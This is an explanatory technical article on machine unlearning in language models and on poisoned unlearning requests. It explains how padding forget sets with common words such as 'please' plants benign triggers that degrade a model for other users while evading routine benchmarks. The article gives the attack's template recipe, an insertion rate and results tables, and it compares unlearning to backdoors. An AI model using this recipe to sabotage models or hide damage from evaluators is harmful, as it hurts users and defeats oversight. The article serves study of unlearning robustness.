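# Unlearning requests padded with common text and the damage they do to language models

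## How a language model is made to forget on request

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, without retraining it from the start. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, people usually do this in response to a request to erase something, such as a person's home address or a publisher's book. The work is motivated partly by privacy law. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the research to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which require services to delete people's data on request.

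The common technique is to briefly train the model further on the text to be erased. That text usually includes ordinary wording as well as secrets. A request about one patient's record, for example, also contains "please", "the patient was" and perhaps a standard legal notice, and the training can suppress these along with the record. The model then gets worse for users who made no request. Someone could also cause this damage on purpose by padding a request with common text. Such a request is poisoned, meaning that its text was altered so that unlearning it harms the model. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the only direct test of this attack on language models so far. Most of the other evidence comes from related experiments, so its relevance to the attack is inferred.

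### Prediction, loss and the cost of starting over

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference seldom matters for this subject.) Training runs the model over real text and charges it, at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. The sum of these charges is the loss:

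$$L(x,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)$$

$x$ is a text of $T$ words, $x_{<t}$ is the words before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. A word to which the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one assigned probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over the whole collection of text. Every document affects the same parameters, so a single document can't be removed from the model by deleting a file.

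The cleanest way to make a model forget a document is to train a new model on everything else. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and uses it as the standard for judging less expensive methods. It is rarely practical. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer would have to keep a complete copy of the training data and pay for the training run, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) treats retraining for each deletion request as infeasible because training costs are rising. The developer would also have to find everything that should be left out. A fact about a person may appear in many documents, and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) likens finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack.

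### The unlearning objective and the methods built on it

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little further on two bodies of text. The forget set is the text passed to the algorithm as the material to be erased. The retain set is text on which the model trains at the same time so that its other abilities survive. Fan and colleagues write the general objective as

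$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

$D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the examples in each. In question-and-answer data, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. In plain text, $x$ is the preceding words and $y$ is the next word. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary prediction loss, and $\lambda \geq 0$ is its weight.

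In practice the retain set is a small sample. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted the computation needed for unlearning to grow only with the size of the request, so they drew one random retain example for every forget example. Jin and colleagues warn that a sample this small has to be chosen carefully, because any difference between its make-up and that of the original training data can itself affect the model.

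Most methods differ in their choice of forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign of the training loss, so that $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after $x$. Each step raises the prediction error on the forget set. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so GA can keep lowering it, and the gradient stays strong even after the text has become very unlikely. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), who were among the first to try unlearning on language models, applied GA to harmful questions and answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches, the loss on those examples had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000, it produced blanks or gibberish, and it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome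 catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference (GD) combines GA on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In the notation above, the version that Maini and colleagues use is GA with $\lambda = 1$.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. Zhang and colleagues took it from preference tuning, a way of training a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They kept the rejected answers, with the forget set in that role, and dropped the preferred ones. The loss is

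$$L_{\text{NPO},\beta}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the text becomes less likely the fraction shrinks towards zero, and so does the loss, which therefore has a floor. The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient. It equals the GA gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

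$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the first step the two models are identical and the weight is 1, so NPO starts out exactly as GA. With $\beta = 1$, text that has become ten times less likely gets a weight of about 0.18, and text that has become a hundred times less likely gets about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes GA. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier and under some conditions on the data, GA moves away from the starting model in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves away only as the logarithm of that number. The slower drift is not guaranteed to stop. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained for longer on a benchmark of news and books and found that NPO also collapsed, though later than GA.

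SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the original model from the formula. Their complaint was that NPO measures progress as distance from the original model, so that it keeps pushing on text the model barely knew and pushes too little on text it had memorised. SimNPO uses the model's own probability, adjusted for the length $|y|$ of the response:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

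The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero.

In "I don't know" training (IDK), Maini and colleagues kept the questions in the forget set but replaced each answer with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". They then trained the model on these pairs and the retain set without reversing the loss. The method needs questions, so it suits question-and-answer data better than running prose.

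RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes a model's representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each word of a text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that RMU trains the model to give words from the forget set one fixed random list of numbers at a chosen layer, while words from the retain set keep their original representations. Later layers then receive little usable information about the forget-set words. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed by a theoretical argument that this makes the model less confident in each word it produces, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods.

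UNDIAL, the method of Dong and colleagues, trains the model on an edited copy of its own output. A model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. At each position in the forget set, UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the word that actually comes next, converts the edited scores to probabilities, and trains the model to match them. If the model has memorised "Lane" as the word after "Quarry", a large enough subtraction makes the word it had ranked second the most likely continuation. The target probabilities stay fixed, so training has a definite end point, unlike with GA or NPO.

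Readers cannot tell from these names whether a retain set was used. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO both with and without one. Fan and colleagues add a retain loss to SimNPO, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the same method as working without an explicit one.

### Two test beds and a score

Much of the evidence comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues built around 200 invented authors. GPT-4, a large commercial model, wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter first trains a model on all 200, then makes it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). Because no other text mentions these authors, training a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones takes little compute. Three further sets of questions, on the remaining invented authors, real authors, and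 general facts about the world, test for damage at increasing distance from the forget set.

TOFU measures the damage with a single figure, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine scores. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest value, so one failed test pulls the whole figure down. When Fan and colleagues unlearned 5 per cent of the authors from Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, GA on its own reduced model utility from 0.62 to 0.00. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field. The benchmark may be too clean for studying padded requests, because it supplies a tidy forget set and a matching retain set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that either would be hard to find in real use.

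RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark of Jin and colleagues, uses 200 famous people whom ordinary models already know about. It has 13,131 questions and other prompts to test whether knowledge of the person is gone, and more than half of these are adversarial, such as role play or questions asked in reverse. Another 11,379 test whether knowledge of closely related subjects has survived. RWKU supplies only the person's name, and the original model writes the passages about that person that serve as the forget set. A service that takes unlearning requests receives the text from outside instead.

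Both benchmarks score answers by ROUGE-L recall, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the reference answer appears in the same order in the model's answer. One of TOFU's reference answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A wrong answer that repeats this sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, while the correct answer "Historical Fiction" scores only 0.2. Similarly, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before it was trained on any text about them, and 0.98 afterwards.

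Dorna and colleagues compared 30 models that had learned the TOFU material with 30 that had not. ROUGE separated the two groups with an accuracy measure of 0.79, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect, so a low score is weak evidence that a model has forgotten a particular fact. The score is more useful for measuring damage. A fall from 0.7 to 0.1 on questions the model used to answer means that its replies have lost most of the expected words, though the score doesn't show whether those replies are refusals or gibberish.

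### The requester's position and two kinds of harm

In Ren and colleagues' setting, the requester supplies the text of the forget set but has no control over the algorithm. The provider runs the unlearning and may defend itself by filtering the text beforehand or training the model further afterwards. A malicious requester wants the updated model to fail for other users and gains nothing from the erasure itself. The attack requires no access to the model's parameters, but the requester must guess reasonably well which words other people will type. Huang and colleagues, who attacked image classifiers, assumed a more capable requester who has some of the training data, knows the unlearning algorithm, and can at least query the model's loss on chosen examples.

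The procedure does not guarantee that the submitted text was ever in the training data, and Huang and colleagues built their attack on this weakness. In language models it was partly deliberate. Yao and colleagues wanted to unlearn general behaviour such as harmfulness, so they allowed examples from outside the training data and proposed collecting them through user reports. Their proposal does not show whether any provider now uses outsiders' text for unlearning, and Huang and colleagues described wide deployment as still to come.

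The resulting harm takes two forms. The model may fail on every prompt, as it does after catastrophic collapse, or only on prompts that contain certain common words, such as "please". A word with this effect is called a benign trigger. The two forms can be told apart by scoring the unlearned model twice on the same questions. Clean utility is its score without the trigger, and trigger utility is its score with the trigger added. A provider who runs a routine benchmark before release would notice a general collapse and could withhold the model, but the same benchmark would probably miss a failure tied to "please" unless its questions contained that word.

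Neither form requires malice, since the training is the same whatever the requester intended. An invented request, submitted as plain text, might read:

> Please remove this record. Ilse Varnhagen was born on 3 May 1961 and lives at 14 Quarry Lane, Aldmere. Then please note that the patient was treated for epilepsy at the clinic in Aldmere. Please do not share this information. If you have any questions, then please contact us at the address above.

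About a dozen of its 53 words are target words, which carry the information to be erased: the name, date, address, town and illness. The rest could appear in almost any letter. Under GA, each occurrence of a word adds a term to the forget loss, so "please" adds four terms and "Varnhagen" adds one.

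## Why unlearning suppresses ordinary words along with the target text

Gradient ascent treats the secret and the ordinary words of a request alike. For a plain text of $T$ words, such as the invented letter about Ilse Varnhagen, the forget loss can be grouped by word:

$$L_f(x,\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\theta) = \sum_{w}\;\sum_{t\,:\,x_t=w} \log p(w \mid x_{<t},\theta)$$

The second form only groups the terms by word $w$. Training lowers the total, which reduces the probability of each word wherever it occurs. Every occurrence has the same coefficient. No part of the formula depends on whether a word is secret, rare or useful elsewhere, so "please" and "Varnhagen" differ only in the probability the model already assigns them. Ren and colleagues base their attack on this lack of distinction. A provider would have to distinguish the words by some other means, as *Not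 All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) does by first using a second language model to pick out the informative ones.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter novels and considered reversing the loss. They imagined a line in which Harry says "Hello. My name is Harry." Penalising the final "Harry", they argued, would make the model unlearn the meaning of "my name is" instead of the books. They added that a model can predict most words in a novel from its general grasp of language, without knowing the story. They offered this argument as an intuition and did not measure the effect, reporting only that the reversed loss did not look promising for the novels. They acknowledged that it had worked on some privacy tasks in earlier research.

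### Two routes to harm

A common word can cause problems as output or as context. It is output when training penalises the model for predicting it. Penalising "please", for example, makes the model less likely to write it in similar places. The word is context when it comes before the penalised prediction, and the model then becomes worse at continuing any text that contains it. In "My name is Harry", for example, "My name is" is the context and "Harry" is the penalised word.

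The context route arises because a model predicts each word from a joint representation of all the words before it. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about an invented book, "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". When the model predicts "Watermelon", the context is "The author of", which contains no target words. Lowering the probability of "Watermelon" therefore trains the model to predict badly after three ordinary words. When it predicts "born", the context includes the title but also "author", which is closely related to "born". Nothing in the loss restricts the suppression to the title. Ren and colleagues call the words that come to trigger this behaviour unlearning signals, and they present the idea as a hypothesis that their experiments test.

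An ordinary word in an unlearning request can do harm through the loss or as context for other words, depending on the format of the request. In plain text, it can do both. In question-and-answer data, the loss covers only the answer, so a "please" in the question can do harm only as context. Harm through context is also possible under "I don't know" training, since the model learns to give that answer after questions containing the word, and under RMU, which scrambles the representations of forget-set words.

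Suppression on the output route also changes the probabilities of other words, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of "Harry Potter's two best friends are", which the original model almost certainly continues with "Ron" or "Hermione". Pushing down "Ron" would mostly promote "Hermione". Suppose the model gives "Ron" 0.60, "Hermione" 0.38 and everything else 0.02. If training lowers only the raw score of "Ron", until its probability is 0.10, "Hermione" rises to about 0.86 and everything else to about 0.04. The model still has the fact but now favors "Hermione" as the first name. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes this as redistribution rather than removal, and as a mathematical consequence of how models turn scores into probabilities.

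### A worked example with one word

How fast does a common word fall? Take a single word in a single context, with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its raw score and $\sigma$ is the function introduced with SimNPO. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$. With a step size of 0.5, each occurrence under GA therefore changes the score by

$$z \leftarrow z - 0.5\,(1-p)$$

Starting from $p=0.9$, which corresponds to $z\approx2.197$, the first occurrence lowers $z$ by 0.05 and leaves $p$ at 0.895. For NPO, multiply each step by the weight from the previous section, which for this word with $\beta=1$ is $2p/(p+0.9)$. Repeating the two rules gives:

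| Occurrences | Probability under GA | Probability under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| 20 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| 30 | 0.036 | 0.218 |
| 50 | 0.0000018 | 0.046 |

Under GA, the first ten occurrences lower $p$ by 0.07, the next ten by 0.26 and the ten after that by 0.53. The fall accelerates because the step is proportional to $1-p$, which grows as $p$ shrinks. Once $p$ is close to zero, each further occurrence lowers $z$ by almost 0.5 and multiplies $p$ by about 0.61, and this continues without limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify the same effect in full-sized models in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so GA gives the most weight to words it has already suppressed.

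NPO makes almost no difference at first. Its weight is still 0.96 after ten occurrences and falls far enough to matter only later, reaching 0.10 after fifty. By then the word has lost about 95 per cent of its original probability. NPO prevents the runaway fall, but it would not protect a word that a request repeats often enough.

The example also shows that predictable words are partly protected. A word with probability $p=0.9$ receives a push of 0.1, whereas a word with probability 0.1 receives a push of 0.9. A short request with a few stock phrases may therefore do those phrases little harm. The protection depends on the probability the model gives a word, however common or rare the word is. If the model has memorised the letter, it may give "Varnhagen" a probability of 0.9 as well, and the two words then receive equal pushes.

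Real NPO is cruder than the table suggests, because it computes one weight for a whole response. If ten words each lose a fifth of their probability, the response becomes about nine times less likely ($0.8^{10}\approx0.107$) and the weight falls to 0.19 for all ten. Target words that lose probability early would therefore protect the common words around them, while common words that lose it early would slow the erasure of the target. Wang and colleagues found that NPO mostly gives large weights to examples that do little damage to other data, but sometimes gives them to damaging ones. They also tested a version that computes the weight word by word. When they unlearned 5 per cent of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B, model utility was 0.53 with ordinary NPO and 0.63 with the word-level version, the same as before unlearning.

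The same test included a weighted version of GA, which multiplies each word's term by a power of its probability so that the push fades as the word becomes unlikely. Both versions included a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text. Plain GA ended with a model utility of 0.00 and the weighted version with 0.64. In that test, then, most of the general collapse came from continuing to push on words that were already suppressed, which was not necessary for erasing the authors. The weighted version still lowered a separate measure of what the model knew about the retained authors from 0.83 to 0.47.

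### How one step affects other text

The worked example followed a score in one context, but users will type the word in others. The damage spreads because the contexts share parameters. Zhang and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain why GA diverges, and it also serves to show this. Let the score of a word $w$ after a context be $\theta_w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of numbers representing the context and $\theta_w$ is the word's own list of parameters. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, an operation known as the inner product. Under GA with step size $\eta$, one occurrence changes $\theta_w$ by $-\eta(1-p)\,x$. In a different context $x'$ the word's score then changes by

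$$-\eta\,(1-p)\,(x\cdot x')$$

When unlearning makes a word less likely in one context, the word also becomes less likely in other contexts with similar representations. Its probability hardly changes in a context whose representation has an inner product near zero with that of the first. Lowering the probability of "please" at the start of one formal request should therefore lower it more in other formal requests than in, say, a line of dialogue.

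The same reasoning works for any model and any pair of texts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, set it out for requests that do not match what a model has learned. Let $F$ be the forget set and $D$ some other text, such as the questions of ordinary users. Let $\mathcal{L}_F$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ be the model's average prediction losses on them, and $g_F$ and $g_D$ the gradients of those losses, meaning the directions in parameter space in which each loss rises fastest. One step of GA moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

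$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta') = \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_F^{\top} H_D\, g_F + \dots$$

where $\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$ is the inner product of the two gradients and $H_D$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_D$. For a small enough step, the terms in $\eta^2$ and beyond are negligible. What remains is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_D \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

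One unlearning step therefore changes the loss on other text $D$ by the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. The model gets worse on $D$ when this product is positive and barely changes on $D$ when it is near zero.

A padded request splits neatly under this formula. Suppose $n_T$ of its $n$ examples are target text and $n_P$ are padding. The loss on the request is an average over all $n$, so its gradient is the weighted average of the gradients of the parts, and

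$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_D \approx \eta\,\frac{n_T}{n}\,\langle g_T, g_D\rangle + \eta\,\frac{n_P}{n}\,\langle g_P, g_D\rangle$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the inner product with the gradient of ordinary text is 0.1 for the target's gradient and 1 for the padding's. A request without padding then does damage of 0.1 per unit of step size. The damage rises to 0.19 if a tenth of the examples are padding, and to 0.55 if half are. A small share of padding can therefore account for much of the harm if its gradient overlaps strongly with that of ordinary text. The same division applies to padding within a sentence, because GA's loss is a sum over words.

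Kim and colleagues made this split for requests that mix memorised facts with facts the model had never learned, and the never-learned part overlapped far more with retained data. Their result doesn't apply directly to padding with stock phrases, because a model usually predicts those well, so their gradients start small even if they point in a harmful direction. The formula shows what to measure, but we can't tell from it in advance whether the small size or the harmful direction matters more. It also shows why training on a retain set may not undo the damage, since that training helps $D$ only as far as its own gradient overlaps with $g_D$.

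Wang and colleagues tracked essentially the same inner product, which they call the G-effect, while unlearning 5 per cent of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B over about 60 steps. With GA, the harm to other data was similar in size to the intended harm to the forget set and followed the same course. Both started near zero and were most severe between steps 20 and 40, much like the slow start and steep fall in the table. The effect was larger in the early layers than in the middle and later ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning distorts general knowledge, which they locate in the early layers. Shared wording also links texts within a forget set. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) notes that texts with short runs of words in common may also be memorised to related degrees, so unlearning them one at a time doesn't control each separately.

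The approximation has serious limits. First, it describes only a single step. In the worked example, the inner product of the word's gradient with itself is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ at the start, so the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.005 per occurrence. Fifty times that is 0.25, which would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.70. The actual probability under GA was 0.0000018. Kim and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict whether performance on a set of data will decline and on which set it will decline more. They recompute it at every step and measure the model's performance separately.

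The formula also leaves out curvature, the $H_D$ term, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their measure. It assumes plain gradient steps, but Wang's and Zhang's teams both trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the actual step may not point along $g_F$. Finally, the loss can rise without the model giving a wrong answer.

The choice of $D$ matters most for hidden damage. If only one ordinary prompt in fifty contains "please", the average over all prompts can stay close to zero while the model gets much worse on those few. Prompts with and without the word therefore need separate inner products, just as trigger utility and clean utility are separate scores.

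### How a forgotten subject spoils an unrelated question

The effect of unlearning tends to spread to the whole prompt. If a model has unlearned *Watermelon on the Moon* and someone asks in one message who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail both questions, although it would answer the second correctly if asked it alone. Without this spread, even a strong association between "please" and the forget set would be fairly harmless, because it would affect only answers about Ilse Varnhagen.

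Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this on TOFU in *Position*. In a single prompt, they combined a question about an author the model should have forgotten, such as Nikolai Abilov, with one about an author it should have remembered, such as Adwoa Ampomah. A model trained from scratch without Abilov invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, which is the desired behaviour. A model unlearned by preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer refusals to the original answers, replied only that it was not sure it could help. Across the whole test, preference optimisation scored well on retained questions asked alone but much worse on the same questions in pairs. So did ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions before they reach the model. The classifier had to allow or refuse each prompt as a whole, and it usually refused the pairs.

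Unlike the other two methods, GA scored about the same in both conditions, though its scores were lower overall than theirs on questions asked alone. Thaker and colleagues ran GA for only one pass over the forget set, and the worked example suggests that a short run may stop before the steep part of the fall. This explanation is an inference, since they did not vary the length of training. In a follow-up, *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built combined questions for four benchmarks, including 400 for TOFU. Unlearned models again gave much less of the retained information when questions were paired, and GA often matched or beat newer methods.

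A single term from the unlearned text can lower a model's accuracy. Thaker and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through RMU, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. In each question they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. They kept the right answer and removed questions whose wording might have made the new option correct. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent over the whole exam and by nearly 30 per cent in college biology. The original model's accuracy generally rose after the same change, presumably because the substitute was easy to rule out, so the unlearning had created the weakness. This is the closest of these experiments to a benign trigger, although "SARS-CoV-2" is a target word and far less common in ordinary prompts than "please".

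*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* explains such failures by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants training examples that link a chosen trigger to a chosen bad output, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In this comparison, the forget set corresponds to the planted examples, its words become triggers, and the bad output is the scrambled representation or lowered probability. The paper assumes that a forget-set word in an ordinary question adds a small random disturbance to the model's internal representation, with variance $\eta$ in each direction (here $\eta$ is not a step size). It then derives that the output shifts by a random amount with covariance $\eta J^{\top}J$, where $J$ measures how sensitive the output is to the representation. Answers therefore become less reliable as the disturbance or the model's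 sensitivity grows, even when the question is unrelated to the forgotten subject.

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, an earlier paper from largely the same group as the attack study, examined the representations directly. They trained the open models Llama 3.1 and Mistral v0.1 on part of TOFU and held back another part. They then used gradient difference and NPO to unlearn some of the authors the models had been trained on. If unlearning had removed those authors, the representations of questions about them should have resembled those for the never-seen authors. Before unlearning, the representations of all three groups (forgotten, retained and never-seen authors) overlapped. Afterwards, those of the forgotten authors lay far from both other groups, which means the models could still recognise them.

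When Ren and colleagues then added a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary one, the representation of the combined prompt moved towards that region, and the models answered the ordinary question less well. The backdoor account instead describes a random disturbance centred on zero, with no preferred direction. Both may be right, since the experiments differ in their prompts and methods, but a consistent shift towards one region would more easily explain why models refuse whole prompts. The evidence for this shift is also weak in places, because the plots reduce representations with thousands of dimensions to two, and the link that Ren and colleagues report between clearer separation and more thorough forgetting rests on only four combinations of model and method.

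These findings suggest suppression rather than removal. A model that had lost all trace of Abilov should not treat a prompt differently because it mentioned him, and the model retrained without him did not. Recovery experiments also support suppression. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which models that had unlearned biosecurity material from medical articles regained some of it after further training on harmless general text. Something in the prompt has to trigger suppression, and the loss does not restrict the trigger to target words.

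Ren and colleagues attribute the breadth of the suppression to the training objective. The forget loss trains the model to answer badly when an unlearning signal is present, and the retain loss trains it to answer well when none is. Neither loss includes prompts that combine a signal with an unrelated question, so training doesn't determine how the model responds to them. If "please" has become a signal, these prompts include every unrelated question that contains the word.

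The experiments with paired questions and "SARS-CoV-2" used the forgotten subject matter itself as the signal, so they support this last step only indirectly. The attack study provides more direct evidence. Ren and colleagues tracked unlearning on TOFU step by step, using a padded forget set. The models began to fail on the forgotten authors and on ordinary prompts containing the added common words at about the same time, between steps 10 and 20.

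## Controlled attacks on language models with common words

Ren and colleagues presented their attack at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and named it the Stealthy Attack. It alters nothing about an erasure request except the wording. The requester takes each text $x$ in the forget set and, with probability 0.33, rewrites it from a template that contains a common word:

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{TEMPLATE}(x) & \text{if } r<0.33\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

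Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each text. In TOFU, which consists of questions and answers, the templates put "Please tell me", "Can you please explain" or "Could you please tell me" before the question, or "please?" after it. In RWKU, where the forget set is prose, the template puts "Then" before a sentence. The inserted words make up 2.13 per cent of the TOFU text and 1.12 per cent of the RWKU text.

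These are small quantities. Ten per cent of TOFU is 400 questions, so about 132 of them became more polite. In the invented letter about Ilse Varnhagen, six of the 53 words are "please" or "then", which is 11 per cent, and its writer meant no harm. (One letter is far less training text than 400 questions, so the percentages alone don't show which request would do more damage.)

On TOFU, "please" appears only in the questions, so it can do harm only as context. It could become a trigger if, for example, training pairs the 400 forget questions with 400 retained ones, as Maini and colleagues did, and the retained questions never contain "please". Every question with the word then carries the forget loss. Of the 668 questions without it, 268 carry the forget loss, or 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if nobody had tampered with the request. Training can therefore lower the total loss by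 teaching the model to treat "please" as a sign of forgotten material and its absence as a weak sign of retained material.

### Results on TOFU

Ren and colleagues first trained two open models, LLaMA 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (seven billion), on the whole of TOFU. They then made the models unlearn 5 or 10 per cent of the invented authors with GD, NPO or IDK, in ten passes over the data. The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, averaged over five runs and three sets of questions (retained invented authors, real authors, and world facts). "Honest" means the same forget set without the inserted words.

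| Model and method | Authors unlearned | Clean utility, honest | Clean utility, attacked | Trigger utility, honest | Trigger utility, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 5% | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.236 |
| LLaMA, GD | 10% | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 5% | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.552 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 10% | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 5% | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.354 |
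| LLaMA, IDK | 10% | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| Mistral, GD | 5% | 0.472 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.183 |
| Mistral, GD | 10% | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, NPO | 5% | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.243 |
| Mistral, NPO | 10% | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| Mistral, IDK | 5% | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.469 | 0.193 |
| Mistral, IDK | 10% | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |

When LLaMA unlearned 10 per cent of the authors with GD, the attack cut trigger utility from 0.683 to 0.160. Clean utility was 0.702 after the honest request and 0.752 after the poisoned one. The most severe case was Mistral with NPO at 10 per cent, where trigger utility fell from 0.556 to 0.012. Before any unlearning, LLaMA had scored 0.940 on clean prompts and Mistral 0.680, so Mistral's score had less room to fall.

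A provider would have had trouble noticing the attack. It changed clean utility by at most 0.05, and raised it in eight of the twelve settings. The score on the forgotten authors, which measures whether the model carried out the request, changed by at most 0.044. Polite phrasing did not cause the drop in trigger utility, since after an honest request trigger utility was never more than 0.062 below clean utility.

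When questions about retained authors contained the trigger, the attacked LLaMA scored 0.187 under GD at 10 per cent and the attacked Mistral scored 0.026 under NPO. Even a model that had never read about TOFU's invented authors scored 0.36, so these scores are too low for ordinary wrong answers. The replies were probably refusals, gibberish or blanks.

The damage also extended beyond invented authors to subjects that did not appear in the request. In the same LLaMA setting, trigger utility fell from 0.715 to 0.136 on facts about the world and from 0.853 to 0.156 on real authors.

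NPO gave some protection on LLaMA when the request was small. The attack lowered trigger utility by 0.189 with a 5 per cent request and by 0.515 with a 10 per cent request. Ren and colleagues suggest that the larger request amplified the effect because each pass over its forget set takes more training steps. But the larger request also contains twice as many polite questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

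The results vary a great deal between runs. For LLaMA with GD at 5 per cent, attacked trigger utility had a mean of 0.236 and a standard deviation of 0.270. Four runs at 0.115 and one at 0.72 could produce those figures, and the attack would have failed completely in the run at 0.72. The standard deviation was 0.188 for LLaMA with GD at 10 per cent and 0.198 for LLaMA with NPO at 10 per cent, but only 0.018 for Mistral with NPO at 10 per cent.

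In every setting, average trigger utility still fell by more than three times the standard error of the attacked mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of five), so the average effect is hard to dismiss as noise. But a real requester would normally get only one run, and in some of these settings a single run could well do little harm.

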